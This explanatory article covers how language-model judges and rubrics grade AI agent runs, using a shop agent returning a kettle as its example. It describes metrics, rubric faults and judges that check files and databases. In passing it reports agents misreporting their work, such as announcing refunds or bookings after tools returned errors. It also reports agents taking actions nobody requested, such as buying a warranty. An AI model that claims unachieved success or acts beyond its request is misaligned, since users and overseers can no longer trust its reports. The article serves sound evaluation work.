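# Grading AI agents with judge models and rubrics, and when such judges can be trusted by default

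## Agent trajectories, judge models and rubrics

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it take actions, such as searching a website, filling in a form, running code or calling a shop's refund system. The model receives an observation, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again, until it stops and reports what it did. A second language model now often judges whether the agent did the job, by reading the record of the run and checking it against a written list of requirements. Developers use these verdicts to compare agents and select training data. Some systems also act on the verdicts directly, accepting or repeating a run without a person looking at it.

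### The record of one run

A shop's customer-service agent serves as the running example. A customer has ordered a blue kettle, a toaster and a set of mugs. The agent is told to return the blue kettle, refund the original card and leave the rest of the order alone. It opens the order, selects the kettle, starts a return, issues a refund and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The ordered record of all this is a trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

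s0, a1, s1, a2, ..., aT, sT

where s0 is what the agent observed before it did anything (here, the instruction and the order page), a1 is its first action, s1 is what it observed next, and T is the number of actions. Their agents operate a web browser, so each observation is a screenshot, and T runs from a handful for filling in a form to hundreds for a long piece of work. Other agents observe text, such as the reply from a refund tool. A full trajectory holds the observations, the actions, the tool outputs and the agent's final report. Some researchers also keep the reasoning that the agent wrote before each action. Engineers often call the same thing a transcript or a trace.

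The agent's final report is only one part of the record, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database may or may not contain a reservation. Similarly, the kettle agent may write "your refund is on its way" right after the refund tool returned an error.

### Why a model does the grading

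Ordinary code is the cheapest grader to run. A script could query the shop's database after the run and confirm that a return exists for the kettle, that the refund went to the original card, and that nothing changed for the toaster and mugs. This check is fast and gives the same answer every time. Anthropic advises developers to use a model only when code can't do the grading.

Somebody has to write each check used to grade an agent, and a new task usually needs a new check. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks on simulated sites, pairs each of its 812 instructions with its own handwritten test, as Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. This is feasible for a benchmark, but much less so for a shop whose customers make requests that nobody listed in advance.

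Other tasks have no fixed answer to test against. In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) assembled 643 tasks on 15 live websites and could give a stable, complete answer for only 22.3% of them. The rest called for summaries, had too many right answers to list, or depended on facts that change, such as flight prices.

A rigid check can also reject good work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after engineers fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the agent a less restrictive setup. Some unknown part of that gain came from the setup. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in several web benchmarks, whose official rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts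 called successful.

Checking the final state also ignores how the agent got there, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, starts from this limit. Suppose the shop agent refunds the toaster by mistake, notices, and charges the customer's card again. The order may end up looking correct, but the customer's bank statement still shows an unexpected refund and a second charge.

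People can catch all of this by reading the trajectory, and other grading methods are still measured against their readings. But reading is slow and expensive, because a run can be hundreds of steps long and the one screenshot that matters may be in the middle. So researchers have a model do most of the reading and use people to check the model.

### Judges, rubrics and human labels

A judge is a language model, together with its prompt and the code around it, that grades a trajectory. The definition includes the prompt and code because they determine what the model sees and how its text becomes a verdict, so changing either may change the verdicts. Rosset and colleagues call the judge a "verifier" and treat it as a function that takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a score.

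That score can take two forms. An outcome verdict is a yes-or-no decision on whether the user's goal was achieved. A process score is the share of applicable points the agent earned for how it worked, whatever the outcome. The two can differ when something outside the agent's control prevents success. For example, if the shop's refund system is down, and the agent does everything right and reports the fault honestly, it should get a high process score and a failed outcome verdict.

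The judge grades against a rubric, a written list of requirements that can each be checked separately. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to make their standards explicit. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and tone. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements, such as "the refund went to the card that paid for the order".

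Atomic criteria suit the kettle task well, if their author words them carefully. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, requires each criterion to have an explicit pass condition, make sense without outside references, test only one thing and be independent of the other criteria. "The agent handled the return and refund properly" breaks two of those rules, because it combines two requirements and "properly" is not an explicit pass condition.

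Human labels are people's verdicts on the same trajectories the judge grades, and they serve as the reference for checking it. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, three experts each labelled the same 100 trajectories pass or fail without seeing the judge's verdicts. They worked from exactly the same material as the judge: its instructions, the completion criteria and a list of the database changes. Disagreements between the experts and the judge therefore reflect differences in judgment rather than information. However, this design cannot reveal evidence missing from the record, because the experts would miss it too.

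### From chat answers to agent runs

The practice began with chatbots. In 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which of two chat answers was better and found that it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They called the method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), which is still its name. Researchers began applying it to agent runs in 2024. In a study by He and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 that could read images judged each run from the task, the agent's answer and its last screenshots, with 85.3% agreement with people. Pan and colleagues tried general-purpose judges on web and phone tasks and reported 74.4% to 92.9% agreement with handwritten tests or human verdicts. In 2025 Lù and colleagues published 1,302 trajectories with expert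 labels for testing the judges themselves. By October 2026 judging could be a routine part of a benchmark. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, a model grades every criterion, and the researchers checked it against people on a sample of 100 runs and found 95.7% agreement. These percentages come from different tasks, agents and reference labels, so they don't show a trend.

### Measuring a judge on one hundred runs

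A bare agreement figure can also mislead. Suppose the shop agent handles 100 requests like the kettle one. People read all 100 trajectories and call 60 of them successes and 40 failures. The judge grades the same runs, with these (invented) results:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say success | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People say failure | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

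The judge passed 8 failed runs (false passes) and rejected 6 successful runs (false fails). Every common measure is calculated from the four inner numbers.

Accuracy is the share of all runs on which the judge and the people agree, which here is (54 + 32) / 100 = 86%. It doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, and it can be high for a useless judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. A judge that passed every run would score 60% here, and 90% if the agent succeeded on 90 runs out of 100.

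Precision is the share of passed runs that actually succeeded, here 54 / 62 = 87%. It matters to anyone who sees only the passed runs, because about one in eight of them is a failure. It doesn't reflect the 6 successful runs that the judge rejected, so a judge could reach 100% by passing a single obvious success and rejecting everything else.

The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes (8 / 40 = 20%). It is easy to confuse with the share of passed runs that are failures, which has the same numerator but a different denominator (8 / 62 = 13%). The false-pass rate describes how the judge treats failures, however common they are. A judge that rejected every run would have a false-pass rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with either the share of successes that the judge passes (54 / 60 = 90%) or the false-fail rate (6 / 60 = 10%).

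Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures rejected, which here is (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%. The judge that passes everything gets 50%, the same as random guessing. The average doesn't show the direction of the errors. A judge that passed only 42 of the 60 successes and none of the failures would also score 85%, but a shop using it would see more successes rejected and no failures passed.

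Cohen's kappa asks how far the agreement exceeds chance. People call 60% of the runs successes and the judge passes 62%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "success" on 0.60 × 0.62 = 37.2% of runs and both would say "failure" on 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2%. Chance agreement is the sum, 52.4%. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the judge actually fills:

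kappa = (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.336 / 0.476 ≈ 0.71

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a statistics guide for medical researchers, find it more intuitive to think about disagreement. Here, the judge and the people disagree on 14% of runs, compared with the 47.6% expected by chance, so 29% of the expected disagreement remains. The guide's example of two obstetricians classifying 20 fetal heart traces has almost the same result, with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.69.

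Kappa has a weakness of its own, which is that chance agreement depends on the mix of successes and failures. *iOSWorld* (2026), another benchmark of phone agents, reports a live case. Because 67% of its rubric criteria were satisfied, chance agreement was high and kappa came out lower for that reason alone. The effect is easy to reproduce with the kettle judge. Keep its behaviour fixed, so that it always passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and change only how good the agent is:

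| Measure | 90 successes, 10 failures | 60 successes, 40 failures | 10 successes, 90 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| Precision | 98% | 87% | 33% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Precision changes the most. With the weak agent in the last column, two out of three runs that the judge passes are failures, although the judge is no worse than before. Real judges may be less consistent across agents, since a stronger agent's failures can look more like successes.

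*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose judges by balanced accuracy, mainly because of this stability. In one of its cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). The first is also better for comparing models, because the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's two pass rates. For the kettle judge that difference is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so a true gap of 10 points between two agents is measured as 7.

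Collot and colleagues make a strong case for using balanced accuracy when the goal is to rank models, which is the purpose they state. The case is weaker for a company that closes customer requests based on the judge's verdict, because a false pass may do far more harm than a false fail, and balanced accuracy weights them equally. Collot and colleagues also dismiss kappa on the ground that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. But the truth about an agent run is a human opinion, and annotators can disagree. When Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label part of their data, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Kappa treats both graders as fallible, so it is worth reporting alongside the two error rates.

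The five measures don't show how many runs they are based on. The 20% false-pass rate is based on 40 failures, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it is roughly 10% to 35%.

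## Defining task completion and writing it as a rubric

Checking a judge against human labels only works if the people who wrote the labels agree on what success means. Suppose the kettle agent returns the right item but issues store credit instead of refunding the card. One labeler calls the run a failure because the customer didn't get the money back. Another calls it mostly good because the agent found the order, returned the right item and reported honestly. The first is grading whether the agent completed the task, and the second is grading how much of the work it did well. The judge's instructions have to specify which to grade.

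### Outcome and process

Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, answers both. It bases the outcome verdict on the end state, seen from the user's point of view: "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" Effort counts only towards the process score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table applies the researchers' rules to some awkward cases.

| What happened | Process score | Outcome verdict |
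|---|---|---|
| A login wall stops the agent, which has no password and reports the problem | Full marks | Failure |
| The usual route fails, and the agent gets the correct result another way | High | Success |
| The item is out of stock, and the agent reports this and buys nothing | Full marks | Failure |
| The agent does the task and also buys a warranty nobody asked for | Some points lost | Failure |
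| The agent announces a refund after the refund tool returned an error | Points lost | Failure |

A developer who trained an agent on outcomes alone would penalise it for honestly reporting that a task was blocked, but an agent trained on process alone could earn full marks without giving users what they asked for.

The warranty makes the outcome a failure even though the agent completed the requested work, because the user now has a charge to cancel. Rosset and colleagues almost always fail the outcome for such side effects, and deduct process points according to their severity. They found only about two side effects per hundred runs when an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 worked through WebTailBench, a set of web tasks.

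False claims need a more careful definition. The researchers penalise an agent for contradicting what the screen showed, for stating something that no screen supports (such as a price that appears nowhere), and for answering without looking at everything the question covers. For example, an agent shouldn't name the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. But an agent that saw no booking option on any page may report that online booking isn't available.

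The agent also has to include what it found in its final answer. One annotator at first gave credit to an agent that had found the right Brooklyn transit maps, then noticed that its final answer didn't list them.

Process and outcome scores for the same agent can differ widely. On 597 WebTailBench runs by the GPT-5 agent, the Universal Verifier counted 63.5% as successes on process and 39.9% on outcome. Blocked tasks probably don't explain the whole gap, because the researchers count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success. A run can lose a few points for the one mistake that ruins the result and still pass on process.

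People also find process harder to judge. When two annotators labelled the same 103 runs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process. The process kappa fell to 0.36 when the researchers split each annotator's rubric scores into two groups at 0.8. Human labels are therefore a weaker reference for a judge's process score than for its outcome verdict, and a company that can act on only one should use the outcome verdict.

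### Failures the agent could have avoided

To score process fairly, the judge has to decide which failures were the agent's fault. Rosset and colleagues treat a failure as uncontrollable if it comes from a login wall, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps automated visitors out), a discontinued product, a sold-out date or a search with no matching result. The agent loses points for controllable failures, which include choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, making false claims, ignoring an available filter and giving up after one failed attempt.

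The rules for process credit don't settle every case. An agent that meets a blocker gets full credit only if it reports the blocker and tries no alternative, yet an agent that gives up too soon loses points for insufficient effort. If an agent looks for another route, finds none and says so, the rules, read literally, give it less credit than an agent that stopped at once, which seems backwards. A rubric's author can avoid this by stating how much effort is enough, for example "tries both the order page and the returns page before reporting that neither works".

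Whether an agent has completed a task also depends on the task's wording. If the task is "Buy organic blueberries, or non-organic ones if there are none" and the shop has no organic ones, an agent that buys non-organic ones has completed it. If the user asked only for organic blueberries, an agent that buys non-organic ones without saying so has made an unauthorised substitution, which is a controllable error.

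### Where the reasonable user is disputable

The reasonable-user standard works well for small faults. Few people would reject an answer because the agent rounded $5.95 to $6. It is less clear whether a user would accept an answer that gives the main venue of the 2025 NeurIPS conference but leaves out the second one in Mexico City.

Rosset and colleagues resolve such doubts by asking what the user primarily intended. They argue that someone who asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy mainly wants the table, so a booking through its competitor OpenTable counts as success unless the user ruled it out. This is debatable, because the user may have a gift card or loyalty points at Resy, and may have named the site to rule out the others. The researchers' list of agent errors also includes silently switching to another source, so the same run could contain a listed error and still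 pass. It would be better to judge the run by whether the agent disclosed the switch, since a user who knows about it can object.

The store credit case shows a deeper difficulty with the principle. Someone has to describe the customer's primary intent before applying it, and that description more or less decides the case. Store credit fails if the intent is to get the money back, but if the intent is to return an unwanted kettle, the form of the refund looks like a detail.

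It isn't always obvious who an agent's user is, so a definition of completion for a business agent has to include the business's rules as well as the customer's request. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, the documentation for a grading tool in the company's Foundry platform for building agents, describes an agent that takes restaurant bookings. A customer asks for a table for 12, but the restaurant's limit is 8. Confirming the booking would please the customer but leave the restaurant with a party it can't seat.

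The Universal Verifier's rules count some tasks as successes before the user has what they asked for. Agents must stop before a payment unless they have permission to make it, so an agent told to buy a face wash, but not given permission to pay, succeeds by adding it to the basket and stopping at the checkout. This safety rule is sensible, but anyone comparing success rates should know that the successes include some unfinished purchases.

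Worked examples help more than the general standard. Rosset and colleagues let an AI research agent revise the judge's prompts. One useful change added the question of whether a reasonable user would find the output useful, and a list of faults to ignore, such as approximate walking times. With this change, the judge accepted more than ten good runs it had been rejecting. A shop could likewise write down its decision on store credit, and on every other dispute as it comes up.

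### From the task to a score

A rubric author starts from the task and lists what has to be true for it to be complete. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a study of rubrics for chat answers, includes a prompt that has a model do this in stages. The model sees only the task. It identifies the required output and any stated constraints, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how an answer is likely to fail, and then writes four to seven questions that a judge can check one at a time.

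Each criterion then gets a maximum number of points, which is its weight. Some criteria are conditional, meaning that they count only if a certain situation arises during the run. Rosset and colleagues calculate the process score as

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

Here is the store-credit run, graded with a rubric of this kind:

| Criterion | Earned | Available |
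|---|---|---|
| The return covers the blue kettle and no other item | 3 | 3 |
| The refund went to the card that paid for the order | 0 | 3 |
| The final report matches what the agent did | 2 | 2 |
| If the return period has ended, the agent tells the customer before acting | not applicable | not applicable |
| **Total** | **5** | **8** |

The process score is 5/8 = 0.625. The outcome is a failure because the customer asked for a refund to the card and received store credit instead.

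The return period hadn't ended, so the last criterion is left out of both the points earned and the points possible. If it is worth 2 points, a judge that wrongly scored it as zero would give 5/10 = 0.5, and one that awarded the points automatically would give 7/10 = 0.7. Neither score would contain more information about what the agent did than the score without that criterion.

The zero on the refund also depends on why the agent gave credit. If the payment provider had refused the card, and the agent had reported this and stopped, the failure would have been outside the agent's control, so it would get 3/3 for that criterion and 8/8 overall, even though the outcome would still be a failure.

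Choosing the weights also takes judgment. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user wants to know the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to hear that there are no flights on those dates. Running the search is worth 2 points, establishing whether direct flights exist is worth 7, and reporting the price is worth 4. The agent earned 1 of the 4 points for the price and 10 of 13 overall, for a score of 0.77. Nine of those 10 points came from preliminary work, although the user wanted the price. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would not have applied and the total available would have been 9 points.

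### How rubrics go wrong

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their judge's improvement in kappa to better rubrics, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They describe several faults that recurred when a model wrote the criteria.

One is the phantom criterion, their term for an invented requirement. A user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on the ticket site Eventbrite, then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The model's rubric also demanded ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Under a rubric limited to the request, the same run got 5 of 6 and passed. Similarly, adding 2 points to the kettle rubric for sending a tracking link that nobody had requested would lower that run's score from 0.625 to 0.5.

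Deleting such criteria explains only some of the improvement in their examples. On a task about a hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop, the score rose from 2 of 8 under the old rubric to 9 of 9 under the new one. Removing the two phantom criteria would have raised the old score only to 2 of 4. The rest of the change came from rewriting and rescoring the criterion for choosing the hotel, which went from no points to full marks.

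A rubric can also penalise one mistake several times. Suppose the kettle rubric had another 3-point criterion, "the order page shows a card refund". The store credit would fail this too, and the score would fall to 5/11 = 0.45 even though the agent had done nothing else wrong. The remedy is to grade each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that point. In one run, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, which it did correctly. The outcome was still a failure, because the user got the wrong man's net worth.

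The third fault arises when a single model call both writes the rubric and grades the run. The model then tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. For example, after reading that the shop had issued store credit, it might write "the customer received the full value of the kettle", and the agent would pass. Rosset and colleagues therefore generate the rubric from the task alone and show the judge the trajectory only afterwards.

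They make an exception for side effects, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do unasked. For example, an agent comparing shipping options for an engine sensor added the sensor to the shopping cart, which no criterion covered. A separate pass over the trajectory looks for such actions and penalizes them. This again allows the rubric to be fitted to the run, but only to take points away.

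### Human-written, generated and learned rubrics

Experts take a long time to write good rubrics, so researchers would like models to write them, but models still miss many of the criteria that people include. *RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones. The best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from broad criteria that people had chosen. In one example, which resembles the login wall, a user made a programming request that nobody could fulfil completely. The human rubric required the answer to state this. The model's rubric instead listed implementation details, such as the use of particular libraries, and led the judge to accept a misleading answer that looked complete and reject an honest one.

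Models seem to write better rubrics when shown examples. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a model's rubrics for medical questions resembled human-written ones only moderately, and that showing the model rubrics for similar questions brought them closer. *Rubricon* starts with several rubrics for the same task, keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad, then adds missing requirements and removes shallow ones. Its scores align 9% better with those from expert rubrics than the best competing generator's scores do, but this doesn't show how far its rubrics still are from an expert's. All of these studies concern written answers, so they may not capture the problems of grading a long agent run.

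*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) tests generated rubrics on agents. A model reads the task description and writes five weighted dimensions, describing what earns each score from 1 to 5. For a hotel booking, the dimensions include search precision, form completion and whether the agent captured a confirmation. A judge then scores every step on every dimension. On tasks from the web benchmark WebArena, the results had a correlation of 0.79 with expert rankings, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 without a rubric.

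Scoring every step on five dimensions takes about 40 model calls per run, so some of this gain could come from extra computation. To check, Ding gave a judge the same number of calls and a fixed rubric of helpfulness, fluency and safety, and the judge reached 0.68. In a separate comparison, a generic fixed rubric scored 0.51, a human-written template for the domain scored 0.65, and a generated rubric scored 0.72 before further refinements. The two results for generic rubrics, 0.68 and 0.51, are hard to reconcile, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. But if the second comparison is right, most of the benefit comes from having criteria for the right kind of task. A shop that mainly handles returns could get much of that benefit from one carefully written template.

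Five domain experts rated the rubrics for 60 tasks, giving the generated ones 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.5 for rubrics written by experts and 1.6 for generic ones. This is a more favourable result than the 53.8% in *RubricBench*, perhaps because approving a list is easier than noticing what it lacks. The missing criteria were often specialised, such as how the agent handled a CAPTCHA. When Ding looked at 50 cases where the judge and the experts disagreed, the most common problem (32%) was that the judge gave too much partial credit on all-or-nothing tasks.

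Another approach is to learn the criteria from runs whose outcomes are known. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RubricForge that does this. A judge first grades labelled runs with a generic rubric. A model then reads the runs the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to fix the mistakes. After several rounds, the system keeps the version whose grades best match the labels on a separate set of runs. Only the text of the rubric changes, so a person can read and edit the result.

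The researchers tried this on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which code compares the final database with the correct one. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its learned rubric had five criteria: the agent identified the customer, verified the order, fulfilled the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, used its tools without errors, and communicated clearly.

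Of 52 failed test runs, the judge wrongly passed 9 with the generic rubric and 6 with the learned one. This is a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "roughly half as often". In all three newly caught runs, the agent claimed or implied success it hadn't achieved. In one, the agent told the customer that the flight was booked after the booking tool had returned the message "payment amount does not add up".

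This is the mistake a shop would most like its judge to catch, but three runs are very little evidence. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. With either rubric, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs. With the learned rubric, its kappa was 0.09 and its accuracy was 77%, while rejecting every run would have given 84%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the learned rubric reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures. The method may do better with a stronger judge, which Quinn and colleagues didn't test.

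The learned criteria deserve some suspicion. "Used its tools without errors" reflects how failed runs tend to look, but an agent that hits an error, tries again and succeeds would also fail it. When the researchers removed this criterion, false passes fell from 6 to 5. The judge also attributed the payment error partly to a failure to identify the customer, which had nothing to do with the error. A verdict that cites a named criterion is easier to check than a bare score, but the judge can cite the wrong criterion.

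People are still a useful source of criteria even when models draft the rubrics. In November 2026, Microsoft added a feature to Foundry that turns a reviewer's notes on one faulty run into a rubric for that case. If the reviewer noticed that the agent had left the 30-day deadline out of an answer about refunds, the next version has to include it. This makes old mistakes hard to repeat but doesn't help with mistakes that no reviewer has noticed yet.

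### Grading one subgoal at a time

Independent criteria suit the kettle task, but many jobs consist of steps that depend on each other. An agent must make a chart before it can put it on a slide. *OSWorld-Pro* divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 dependent subgoals, about nine per task. A model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. For each step in a trajectory, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

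Grading each subgoal shows how far an agent got, which a final check can't. If only the finished file counts, an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both get zero. Step-level grades also show wasted effort. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on unrelated actions.

The benchmark counts a subgoal as complete if any step completed it, so an agent that made the chart and later deleted it would apparently keep the credit. Subgoal grades are therefore a poor substitute for checking the end state.

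The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was eventually complete, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising infeasible subgoals. On a measure that weights feasible and infeasible cases equally, it scored 61.9 out of 100, while people scored 91.6. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, but the judge marked only 5.1%.

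The weakness matters beyond this benchmark because the same judgment determines whether a failure was controllable and whether a conditional criterion applies. A judge that labels every task feasible will attribute failures on impossible tasks to the agent. *OSWorld-Pro* avoids this problem in its headline score by using human feasibility labels, but a team handling new requests won't have them.

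### Averages and checklists

A rubric also needs a rule for turning the grades on each criterion into a pass or a fail. A weighted average lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, even though sometimes it shouldn't. Ding describes an agent that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. With a weight of 0.3 on reasoning, the average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which passes a threshold of 3.5 although the reasoning was useless. Raising the threshold above 3.8 would catch this run, but it would also reject one that earned a decent 3.7 on everything. Ding therefore also sets a minimum for each dimension, which raised the correlation with experts from 0.75 to 0.79.

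Microsoft's restaurant example shows how much an average can hide. The rubric has six criteria with weights totaling 31, including 5 for enforcing the restaurant's rules. The judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5, and the software divides the weighted average by 5 and passes any result of 0.5 or higher. When the agent books the table for 12, the judge gives it 1 for enforcing the rules, and the total is 0.35, which is a clear fail.

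But the total is that low only because the judge also cited the oversized party when it marked down four of the other five criteria. If it had penalized the violation once and kept its separate deduction for not confirming a time, the score would have been 0.79 and the booking would have passed. So the example reaches the right verdict because it repeats a penalty, which Rosset and colleagues advise against. Separating the criteria better would have made the verdict wrong, unless the rubric's author also changed how the scores combine.

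The simplest change is to require the agent to pass every applicable criterion on a checklist. Microsoft added this option to Foundry in November 2026, and said one reason was that failed requirements could otherwise be hidden. Microsoft's new safety rubrics also report forbidden behaviour separately from refusals of legitimate requests, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on the other.

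Scoring agents by subgoals or by whole tasks can change which one looks best. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%. But Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for Sol. Opus 4.8 missed more subgoals, but in fewer tasks. A user who needs a complete presentation would prefer Opus 4.8, while someone who plans to finish the work by hand might prefer Sol.

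When a run must meet every criterion on a checklist to pass, mistakes by the judge or the rubric's author affect the result more than they would in an averaged score. If a judge correctly recognises a satisfied criterion 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass only 74% of perfect runs on a ten-item checklist (0.97^10). A requirement that isn't part of the task lowers an average by a few points, but on a checklist it can make every run fail. A long, unreviewed checklist written by a model is therefore likely to reject a lot of good work.

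For the kettle task, it makes sense to limit the checklist to requirements that the customer or the shop would refuse to waive: the right item, the original card, an honest report and no unrequested charges. Tone and efficiency can go into a separate average that helps developers improve the agent, but a high average should not let the agent pass if it gave store credit instead of a refund.

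## What the judge reads and how it reaches a verdict

Each item on the kettle checklist needs its own evidence. The return form shows which item the agent selected, the refund page shows where the money went, and the agent's last message shows what it told the customer. If the judge doesn't receive the refund page, it has to guess where the money went, however good its model and rubric are.

Judges differ a lot in how much of a run they read. The table compares five designs. A3 and AndroidArena are phone-agent benchmarks that come with their own judges.

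| What the judge reads | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The last screen | A3's final-state judge | Work that is no longer visible, and mistakes along the way |
| The agent's answer and the latest screenshots | WebVoyager's judge | Early events in a long run, and actions that left no mark on the screen |
| Selected screenshots and the action log | WebJudge | Anything on a discarded screenshot, and faults in the final answer |
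| A text log of actions and screen elements | AndroidArena's judge | Layout, pictures and anything else the text leaves out |
| The files, databases and screens the agent left behind | VeriCUA | Systems the judge can't access, and temporary effects that left no trace |

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a phone agent that had to create a subfolder. The agent created the folder and then moved to another screen. Most of the judges in the study relied on the last screenshot and rejected the run. A judge that receives only the last screenshot can't avoid this mistake.

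He et al. left open how many of the latest screenshots WebVoyager's judge should read. Since then, *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a web agent, has used the last 5, *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (2025) has used the last 15, and Rosset et al. have allowed up to 30. Two success rates from "the WebVoyager judge" may therefore be based on different evidence. The judge also doesn't read the action log, so it has to infer what the agent did from the screenshots and the agent's own account, which may be false.

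WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. WebJudge extracts the key points from the task, scores each screenshot for relevance, and decides from the most relevant screenshots and the full action log. According to Rosset and colleagues, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge under the same conditions. But without the final answer, it can't easily detect that an agent found the right information and failed to report it, as in the Brooklyn maps run.

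*StructAgent* (2026) used a judge of the same design with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, and checked it on 150 labelled runs. The judge agreed with people on 129, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly rejected 14. The paper's false-positive figure of 4.7% is a share of all 150 runs, so the share of failed runs that the judge passed is higher.

### Judges that inspect the environment

Even a judge that reads the record perfectly will fail if the record lacks the evidence it needs. In another case from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to create a note on a phone. The screen showed the right file name and text, so the judges passed the run, but the agent had never saved the note, so the file didn't exist. A judge with access to the phone's storage could have checked for the file.

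*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) gave this kind of access to a judge that is itself an agent and grades other agents on 55 software development tasks. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the judge agreed with human experts about 90% of the time across 365 requirements, while an ordinary model judge typically reaches 60–70%. It cost $30.58 to run, compared with $1,297.50 for the experts. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), notes that the method is hard to apply to other fields. Coding suits it because the agent's work consists of files that the judge can open.

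Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested VeriCUA on phones and desktop computers. It starts working after the agent stops. It first explores the device to find the available apps and databases, then writes a rubric and chooses checks one at a time, based on what it has found so far. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query a database. For the kettle task, it would look up the refund record much as a handwritten script would, but the model would work out the query itself.

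This order conflicts with Rosset and colleagues' advice to write the rubric before seeing anything the agent did. To avoid fitting the rubric to the run, Sun and colleagues require every mandatory criterion to follow from the instruction, so the judge can use what it learned about the device only to decide where to look.

VeriCUA accepts a file, a database record or a screen captured after an action as evidence that a criterion is met, but not the agent's statement that it finished. The judge marks a criterion as unmet only if two separate checks agree that it is, and abstains if the evidence is inconclusive. In one run, an agent recorded three clips when the task asked for one video. Two simpler judges passed the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media database.

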